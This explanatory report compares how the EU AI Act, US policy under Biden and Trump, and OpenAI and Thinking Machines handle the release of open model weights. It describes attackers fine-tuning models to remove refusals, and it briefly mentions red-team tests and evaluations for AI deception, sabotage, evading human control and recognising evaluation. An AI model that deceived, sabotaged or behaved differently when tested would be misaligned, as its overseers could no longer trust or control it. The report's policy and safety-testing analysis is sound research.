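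### Three models under both tests

Suppose Wren's developer releases it under Apache 2.0. A third invented model, Plover, took the same amount of compute to train, but its licence makes any company with more than 100 million monthly users pay. Heron's developer drops its ban on military use and also adopts Apache 2.0. All three developers are based outside the EU and publish the required information.

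| Duty | Wren: permissive, $3 \times 10^{24}$ | Plover: capped, $3 \times 10^{24}$ | Heron: permissive, $2 \times 10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
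| Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

Plover's cap means its developer must do some paperwork and appoint a representative, but it adds no safety duties. Changing Heron's licence did not reduce its developer's duties under the Act, which would be the same with the military clause, with a cap like Plover's, or with the weights kept private. The exemption benefits only smaller open models, so it gives companies no incentive to publish one as large as Heron.

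### When someone else modifies the model

People often modify the open models they download, and the Act does not specify when they become responsible for the result. The Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which it judges in practice by compute. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For Heron, that threshold is about $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

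If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. A modifier who becomes a provider by crossing the threshold has to document only the changes and the added data. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier also takes on the safety duties and must notify the Commission.

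The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. The rule protects the small firms and hobbyists who adapt open models, but it also misses modifications that greatly affect safety. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a small fraction of the original compute, so someone who does this to Heron and reposts it does not become a provider by the Commission's measure, even though they have changed the risk considerably.

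That leaves Heron's developer to deal with the problem in advance. The Commission holds developers who make large modifications responsible because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee what they will do. This implies that a provider should foresee smaller changes, including the removal of refusals, and test for them before publishing the weights.

### Who can change the thresholds

Changing the exemption would take a new law, passed by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The $10^{25}$ figure is easier to change. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, using a delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts under powers granted in the law. Parliament or the Council can block such an act by objecting. The $10^{23}$ figure and the one-third rule appear only in the guidelines, which the Commission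 can revise by itself.

The Commission has been slow to use its power to update the main threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon exceed it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

Two months earlier, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. On 23 November 2026 the Commission's edition of the Act still gave the threshold as $10^{25}$.

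### Is the line in the right place?

Open-source developers have the most to gain from a higher threshold, because models that no longer fell in the systemic-risk class could qualify for the exemption again. They can fairly object that the current threshold was chosen for the frontier models of 2023 and now burdens models well behind the frontier. Developers can contest the classification, but this only partly answers the objection. A company with a legal department can compile benchmark results and wait for the Commission's decision, while a research collective may not have the staff to do so.

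Critics can also ask why a large open model should lose the exemption from documentation requirements too, since its weights are just as public as a small model's. The best reply is that regulators cannot judge a developer's risk assessment without knowing how it trained and tested the model, which they cannot learn from the weights.

The Commission has already made a concession to smaller developers. During its consultation, it proposed a different compute threshold for general-purpose models, based partly on examples from universities and research non-profits. It dropped those examples as unrepresentative and settled on $10^{23}$. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face's community pages, also says that models made for research can be wholly or partly exempt.

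There is also a case for narrowing the exemption. The Commission denies it to models whose licences cap user numbers or restrict commercial use, which addresses Jordan Maris's worry about regulatory relief for restrictive licences. But a company that builds on an exempt model may still want to know how the developer trained and tested it. It can run its own tests, though the Act gives it no right to the developer's results.

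The most serious weakness concerns models like Wren, which could be dangerous without reaching the threshold. The Commission can designate such models as posing systemic risk, but the extra duties start only when the provider learns of the decision, and by then thousands of people may already have the weights.

Under the Act, a model that matches the most advanced ones belongs in the systemic-risk class even if it falls below the compute threshold. But the Commission must define the benchmarks for this by delegated act, and the guidelines confirm that until it does, only compute obliges an original developer to notify. Raising the compute threshold before then would relieve some developers it unfairly catches, but would also leave more of the capable open models unexamined.

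### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models and order a provider to reduce risks. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall of open weights would reach only the copies that the provider or a cooperative host controls. The Commission says it will use these powers when talks with a company are not enough.

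Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain those models if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify any gaps in the copyright policy and training summary.

The AI Office used its powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the Office asked developers of advanced models about safety, security and outside evaluations. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks.

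Open-source developers must still provide these summaries, so the exemption would not excuse any of them from answering the Commission's requests. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that the Commission was reviewing the replies. The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not mean it has found a breach.

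Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mistral, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 without changing the exemption or the threshold. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028. The delay indirectly helps companies that build such systems on exempt open models, because no one has to give them documentation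 about the model and they now have longer to gather what they need.

In July 2026, the European Commission opened a channel through which companies that build on a model can also complain if they think its provider has broken the rules. Their complaints could test doubtful licences. If a developer calls its model open source and withholds the documentation, a customer who believes the licence fails the Commission's test has grounds to complain.

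The AI Office may struggle to pursue many such cases. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the policy group Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

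## Why the US government chose in 2024 to monitor open weights

The United States also had a compute threshold, set at $10^{26}$ FLOP, but used it only to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Joe Biden introduced it in October 2023 in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in which he also asked for advice on open weights. Nine months later, officials recommended letting developers publish weights, monitoring for signs of danger and keeping the option of restricting later models.

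### The order and its reporting threshold

The order dealt with "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could also do serious harm. To fall under the definition, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

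- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, for use in powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control through deception

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. This rule makes sense for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards with further training.

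The definition combined a capability threshold with a minimum size, but the reporting duty initially depended on the compute used in training. Companies had to give the government information about their models, including the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models this covered and to update the conditions regularly. Until the Secretary set those conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was $10^{23}$.

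Heron, the invented model from the earlier sections, took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission but would have had nothing to report in Washington. The biological threshold was far stricter. Heron's 4,000 chips together manage $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second, so they would reach it in

$$\frac{10^{23}}{4 \times 10^{18}} = 25{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

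or about seven hours. The same chips would need more than nine months to reach $10^{26}$.

A developer above either threshold had to report but could still publish the weights. The order separately gave the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on whether the government should limit publication.

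### How NTIA defined added risk

NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its findings that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It judged open weights by their marginal risk and marginal benefit, and broke the idea into three comparisons. An effect counted as marginal only if:

1. it was greater for a model with open weights than for a similar closed model
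2. it was greater for a dual-use foundation model than for smaller models or other technology, such as search engines
3. it would come from future open models, over and above those already public

The last comparison matters only for rules that limit publication, since nobody can withdraw published weights. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to publish another.

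For example, evidence that a new open model can explain how to grow a dangerous microbe would count only if people could not get the same explanation from closed models, search engines or existing open models.

Evidence strong enough to justify restrictions was hard to find. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they can establish a baseline but cannot measure what an unreleased model would add. NTIA warned that such evidence might appear only after someone had built or released the dangerous model.

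### What the evidence showed

NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than the internet already did. Besides instructions, an attacker needs materials, laboratory equipment and the skill to use them. However, someone with the weights could fine-tune a model on specialist data without the developer's knowledge, and earlier safety tests may not have covered every open model. The finding was therefore weak evidence about later models, though it was good evidence about those of 2024.

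NTIA thought that open models might help cyberattackers most with phishing in the near term. Attackers could already get capable hacking tools for free, so some might not bother to adopt a new one. Defenders also benefited from open weights, because they could adapt a model to spot threats in their own network traffic without sending that data to another company. NTIA could not tell whether attackers or defenders gained more.

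NTIA was more certain about sexual images, concluding that open models had increased the risk beyond what closed models and older technology posed. Open image models had made it easy to produce realistic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. Closed providers are better able to block such requests. The volume of this material was growing faster than platforms and police could handle.

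Yet the image models responsible were too small to be dual-use foundation models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the best known, has 860 million parameters, while the order's definition requires at least tens of billions. A restriction on dual-use foundation models would therefore not have covered the models with the clearest evidence of harm. That is a reason to doubt the size requirement, but it does not show that larger text models should have stayed closed.

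Publishing model weights could either hurt or help US foreign policy. A rival state could use American open models in military research and partly offset US controls on chip exports. But if American developers did not publish their weights, other countries might build on models from elsewhere. OpenAI told NTIA that it had cut off hackers with links to foreign governments, which it could do because it hosts its own models. NTIA accepted the example but noted that these adversaries had used closed models even though open ones were available.

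NTIA was also cautious about the economic benefits, warning that a market with many open models might look more competitive than it was. Open weights help small firms build products, but they do not give those firms the resources to train a leading model. Meta alone expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024. The planned National AI Research Resource, a public programme to give researchers computing power and data, had a proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years.

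### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA then compared three policies in its *Policy Approaches* chapter. One was restriction, which could mean a ban on publishing certain weights, an export control, a compulsory staged release or official review of licences. Such rules might keep a model with unusual biological capabilities away from amateurs, or slow a rival state's progress. But American restrictions would achieve little if developers abroad published comparable models. They could also drive investment overseas and make it harder for outside researchers to study safety.

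Several commenters also objected that restricting weights could violate the First Amendment, because US courts have sometimes treated source code as protected speech. Others disagreed. NTIA left the question open, though it thought courts would object less to a restriction based on what a model does, such as evading human control, than to one based on what it expresses.

At the other extreme, the government could leave developers unregulated or promote openness, for example through subsidies and public purchasing. This would burden companies least, but NTIA thought it would leave officials less able to understand the risks as they emerged.

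Monitoring would cost public money and require companies to share information, and NTIA admitted that, if done badly, it could use up the budget without reducing much risk. NTIA still recommended it as a middle course, because the evidence showed neither that restrictions were warranted nor that they never would be.

In choosing not to restrict open weights in the meantime, NTIA accepted the risk of a mistaken release to avoid a needless ban. Nobody can undo a mistaken release, but it may do no damage for years, while a needless ban would hurt research and competition immediately, until the government lifted it. Since NTIA had found no existing model that gave added help with weapons, it was reasonable in 2024 to worry more about the ban. The argument depends on that finding and gets weaker as models improve.

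NTIA also argues in its *Recommendations* chapter that a ban would have cut off the evidence officials needed. This argument is less persuasive, because approved researchers can study weights that the public cannot download. NTIA itself proposed giving researchers this kind of controlled access when a model might be risky and too little was known about it.

### The monitoring cycle

The agency proposed a cycle in which officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them.

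To collect evidence, the government would encourage audits and safety tests, and require them where it had the authority. It would also decide which open models should be tested before release. For each risk, officials would keep a file with one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as how well an AI agent can act in the outside world, or social, such as how many people use a system or how easily people can buy a dangerous material.

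The most useful indicators were those that gave early warning. NTIA expected open models to acquire the abilities of leading closed models after some delay, so officials could test a closed model now to learn what open models would be able to do later. This is a good answer to the problem that evidence about open models arrives too late, provided that the government has enough access to closed models and the delay gives it time to act.

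NTIA wanted the government to measure how long open models take to match the capabilities of leading closed ones, a delay it called the "policymaking runway". It also listed ten factors for deciding which models to watch, including parameters, training compute, data, range of tasks, measured abilities and number of users.

The agency added the other factors because it did not trust model size alone. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released within six months of the executive order, outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. The names give the models' sizes in billions of parameters, so only the weaker model met the order's minimum size. Some biological design tools, which help scientists design proteins or DNA, have only a few hundred million parameters.

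Falling training costs complicate any numerical threshold. NTIA cited a rule of thumb from a former head of the AI company Mosaic that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls to a quarter each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in two years. NTIA took no position on whether the threshold should fall or rise in response. It gave one argument for lowering it, that models of the same size become more capable, and one for raising it, that a rule covering thousands of small developers would be impossible to enforce.

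Officials would consider intervening when marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. They could ban publication of the weights but allow the developer to host the model, or in extreme cases stop all public access. They could also leave the model unrestricted and make attacks harder, for example with better email filters or tighter rules on buying laboratory supplies.

### Could officials have used the triggers?

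NTIA included a worked example, in which AI makes it easier for someone within the United States to build a weapon. Officials would use two indicators: how much education someone needs to build the weapon with a model's help, and how hard it is to get the materials. Each combination leads to one or more responses:

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
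|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers stand for the following:

- 0: do nothing
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model
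- 2: restrict specific materials
- 3: control the use of sensitive data, such as biological data, to fine-tune closed models through an API

For instance, if a model lets someone with a master's degree build a weapon from unregulated supplies, the government should consider restricting that class of model or the supplies.

The table improves on a compute threshold because it starts from the harm and takes account of obstacles outside the model, so better regulation of materials can make the same model acceptable to publish. But the table does not determine when the government should restrict open weights. Restriction is an option in eleven of the sixteen cells and the only option in just two. In eight cells, officials could choose to control the fine-tuning of closed models, which would have no effect on an open one.

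The indicators are also vague. NTIA would have experts test leading models and judge how much help they add, but it did not specify how many people should attempt the task, how often they must succeed, or whether testers should first remove the model's safeguards. For open weights, removing the safeguards first can decide the result. The table also contains no measure of benefits, though the general rule requires officials to weigh them.

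To compare risks with benefits, officials would also need to know whom a restriction delays. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this as a race for substitutes. If a developer keeps a model closed, a well-funded attacker may steal the weights, distil the model or find a foreign equivalent, while a small company trying to defend itself waits longer. For a group $i$, the capability that an immediate release adds, measured $t$ years later, is

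$$\Delta C_i = q_i e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

$q_i$ is how useful the model is to group $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the rate at which the group's members would otherwise find a substitute. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, a release has therefore added 39% of the model's usefulness to sophisticated attackers and 50% to defenders. Amateur attackers have almost no other source, so a release gives them nearly all of the model's usefulness.

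These rates are assumptions, and Commey finds that the best policy depends strongly on them. The model is still useful because it identifies what officials would have to estimate: each group's access to substitutes, the number of new attackers, and the harm each could do. The policymaking runway is a single figure, the time until an open model catches up with a closed one, and does not distinguish a foreign intelligence service from a hobbyist.

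NTIA's triggers were therefore too loose for officials to apply or developers to predict. The agency acknowledged this by describing the table as an illustration of the process, recommending no thresholds, and leaving the details to specialists. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of these risks.

The time between a closed model crossing a threshold and an open model doing the same has also shrunk, to a few months by one recent estimate. NTIA took nine months to consult the public and recommend a policy, and it did not have to draft a restriction, defend it in court or persuade other countries to join. A government that started only when a closed model crossed a threshold, and moved at the same pace, could still be deliberating when an open model crossed it. To act in time, it would need to agree on its response, and the legal authority for it, before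 that process began.

### The export rule of January 2025

The Biden administration placed export controls on some model weights but exempted open ones. On 13 January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on the export of advanced chips and AI models. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the new control as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The control did not cover weights that anyone could freely download, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

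Open models also determined which closed models the rule covered. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the rule exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model. If that open-weight model had taken $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, a company could have exported the weights of a closed model that took $3 \times 10^{26}$ without a licence under this control. If the open-weight model had taken only $2 \times 10^{26}$, the company might have needed one.

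The threshold therefore rose with the training compute of the best open model. This avoided the European Commission's difficulty with its fixed threshold, which needs a formal amendment to keep up. The rising threshold also followed from marginal reasoning, since there is little point in denying a foreign buyer a closed model if it can download a stronger one.

But the threshold depended on training compute rather than ability. If a developer had published a leading model trained with relatively little compute, open models would have improved without raising the threshold. Companies might also struggle to find out how much compute another developer's model had used. The law firm ArentFox Schiff noted that the comparison could be difficult, and that a company could ask BIS to classify its model instead.

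Oddly, the rule could also require a company to get a licence to send closed weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone. This makes sense if the aim was to protect models that companies wanted to keep secret, but less sense if it was to keep dangerous abilities from hostile states, because publication would give those states the same abilities and could also raise the threshold for closed models.

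The AI diffusion rule was never tested in practice. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Commerce promised to issue a replacement later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### What remains of the 2024 plan

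By then the reporting duty had also lost its basis, because Donald Trump had revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to identify any actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new administration's policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. The NTIA report was only advice, so there was no rule to repeal and no one was obliged to follow it.

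The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open models. This was close to promoting openness, an option NTIA had considered and rejected as a policy on its own. Both administrations wanted the government to support open models, which NTIA had proposed doing through research funding and subsidies. They differed on whether that support should come with a system for deciding when to stop.

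An executive order of June 2026 has since restored some government testing of advanced models, though the testing is voluntary and involves no licensing. Open-weight models were exempt as of August, when officials told AI companies that the government was considering including such models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Officials can therefore still learn from closed models what open ones may soon be able to do, as NTIA intended, but the order gives them no power to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights.

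## How OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested models before publishing the weights

OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, at first withholding the full version for fear of misuse. Commey calls this the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. Developers in the United States still decide for themselves when a model is safe to publish. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, and Thinking Machines' Inkling, released in July 2026, show what a company's own standard for release can look like. Inkling was the first model from Thinking Machines, a start-up that OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded.

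### What OpenAI wanted to know about gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The larger one runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip managed $10^{15}$ operations a second, like the chips that trained the invented model Heron, the total was

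$$2.1 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

OpenAI trained the model with less compute than the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, so the AI Act's safety duties probably did not apply. The model mainly had to meet OpenAI's own rules, called the Preparedness Framework.

The framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its abilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. In self-improvement, it must be as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

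OpenAI found that the model, as shipped, was below High in all three categories. Because users can change an open-weight model, OpenAI also asked:

- Could a determined misuser train gpt-oss-120b until it reached High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
- Would publishing it significantly advance the biological abilities of open models?

The first question compares the model with a fixed limit, and the second compares it with other models people can download. OpenAI did not try to raise the model's self-improvement abilities because it judged them far from High and thought further training was unlikely to add much.

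### Simulating a determined misuser

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers played the role of an attacker, using the company's best training methods. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general ability intact. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity. They kept the altered models private.

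This test was harder than those developers of open models had usually reported. Google and Meta, for example, had published how often their models refused unsafe requests, which measures only the version they released. However, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker left out a better-resourced organisation, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the result.

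### How gpt-oss scored

The biology tests compared models with human experts. The rows below cover the fine-tuned gpt-oss and the models OpenAI compared it with. The first four come from the model card and the last from the research paper.

| Test | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' consensus answers) | Every model scored between the two |
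| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Every model scored higher |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median); 54% (a stronger expert baseline) | Every model scored below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Every model scored lower |
| Long written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored higher; the released version scored 0% because it refused |

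In the last row, the model's score rose from zero to above the expert level after fine-tuning, so readers can learn little about an open model from its refusal score. But the fine-tuned model still could not match experts at working out why an experiment had failed.

OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. In the research paper, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on laboratory know-how and trailed it on OpenAI's other biology tests. In the model card, whose figures come from a slightly different version of gpt-oss, o3 also led on know-how. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests and found the fine-tuned model about level with o3 on average.

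A model level with o3 was not far below OpenAI's High threshold in biology. OpenAI had already begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA. The case for keeping these models below High therefore rested heavily on that one test until OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also fell short.

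SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1, then the strongest open model available for comparison. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, two other Chinese developers published Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI ran its own tests on them and concluded that, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. It did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. That would make gpt-oss look riskier by comparison, which is safer than making it look less risky.

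To test cybersecurity skills, the researchers used contest exercises in which a player must break into a flawed program to find hidden text. On professional-level exercises, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. OpenAI also built five simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish, and no model completed any of them unaided.

An attacker can try more than once, so the researchers estimated how the share of professional exercises solved would grow with $k$ attempts:

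$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and $\alpha$ accounts for repeated attempts often failing in the same way. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the exercises. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

Extra cybersecurity training helped very little. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. This is reassuring about gpt-oss but gives no lasting protection, because developers are working to fix these weaknesses in every new model.

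Filtering the training data also helped less than one might hope. OpenAI had roughly halved some biology-related data, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar closed model whose data OpenAI had not reduced. Halving is a mild measure, so the result does not contradict the research in which models trained on thoroughly filtered data resisted tampering.

### What the outside reviewers could check

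OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. It gave them an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. OpenAI replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, added training data on faulty procedures and reported how much refusals contributed to each failure.

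One suggestion was to drop ProtocolQA from OpenAI's criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI declined, replying that no other test gave the same warning signal. The case that gpt-oss was below High depended heavily on ProtocolQA, so dropping it without a good replacement would have weakened that case.

METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and had it remove a reference to a confidential draft. METR says it did not change its conclusions.

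METR's main complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose the figures or the reasons for them. Readers can compare gpt-oss with individual expert scores, but they cannot tell how many of those scores a model must beat, or by how much, to count as High. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made the final judgment and concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field.

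### Thinking Machines' staged path

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and described it as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The model has 975 billion parameters, accepts text, images and sound, and is available under the Apache 2.0 licence. The company makes money from Tinker, a fine-tuning service, and presents Inkling as a good starting point for customers who want to adapt a model.

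The lab explained its release policy two weeks later, in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The decision depends on how dangerous the model is and on how well the rest of society can defend itself. A company that patches its software quickly, for instance, has less to fear from a model that finds flaws. The lab therefore proposes to widen access in steps, each of which gives someone time to prepare:

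- Selected defenders use the model through an API, find weaknesses and repair their systems.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the lab's servers to build tools that detect attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings to learn how its safeguards fail.
- The public uses it while the lab monitors for abuse and can still revoke access.
- The lab publishes the weights.

At each point, the lab intends to choose "the most open option the evidence supports", so a model might stay on the lab's servers indefinitely, or become safe to publish later because defences have improved.

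Early access is useful only if defenders act on it in time. Commey models this as a race in which the chosen defenders must put protection in place before attackers find a substitute model and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of $\mu$ a year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of $\lambda$, and the private period lasts $\tau$ years, the chance that the defenders win is

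$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

If defenders need three months on average ($\mu = 4$) and sophisticated attackers match Commey's baseline of $\lambda = 0.95$, a one-month head start succeeds 27% of the time and a six-month one 74%. Even with no time limit, the chance is only 81%, because some attackers will already have found another model. These figures depend on assumed rates, but they suggest that a head start of a few weeks achieves little unless defenders move very fast.

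Thinking Machines reasoned that a head start achieves nothing if attackers can already download an equally capable model, so it published Inkling's weights on the same day it opened access through Tinker. Only the outside testers had the model earlier. Staged release is therefore mostly a plan for stronger models, and the lab has not yet shown how it would hold one back. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* notes that publishing Inkling's weights does not commit the company to publishing those of later models.

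### How the lab assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines ran its own tests of the model's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, its response to harmful requests, and its handling of harmful text, images and sound in 17 languages. It also hired four outside organisations. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research tested the model for deception, sabotage and the ability to recognise that it was being evaluated.

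The lab then trained variants to comply with harmful requests and tested them for dangerous abilities. It reported that the variants gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and were comparable to existing open models.

Thinking Machines adds that matching existing models is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. This is sensible because two models with the same test scores can differ greatly in how many people can misuse them. The lab concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

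Outsiders have little evidence to check that conclusion, because neither the policy nor Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for dangerous abilities. The published safety figures measure refusals. Inkling refused 78.0% of harmful requests on the FORTRESS benchmark, compared with 77.6% for the next-best open model in the comparison and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the lab says that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open model. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, remarked that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs.

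### Why Inkling-Small came later

Thinking Machines previewed a smaller model, Inkling-Small, alongside Inkling but withheld its weights until it had finished testing. It published them 15 days later, on 30 July, with the same conclusion about risk. It did not say that the tests had raised any particular concern.

Testing Inkling-Small separately made sense because more people can run it without outside help and it was no weaker than Inkling on several measures. A compressed version runs on a single high-end chip with 180 gigabytes of memory, whereas Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, Inkling-Small's score rose in two weeks from 52.7% for the preview to 64.7% in Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), slightly above Inkling's 63.8%. Over the same period, the share of harmful FORTRESS requests it refused fell from 75.6%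 to 71.6%.

The changes show why a developer should test the exact version it intends to publish. Safety tests of the July preview would have measured a noticeably less capable model.

### How the two bars differ

| | gpt-oss | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | OpenAI's "High" level | None published |
| Comparison | o3 and leading open models | Existing open models, plus ease of misuse |
| Altered versions | Refusals removed, then extra training in biology and cybersecurity | Refusals removed |
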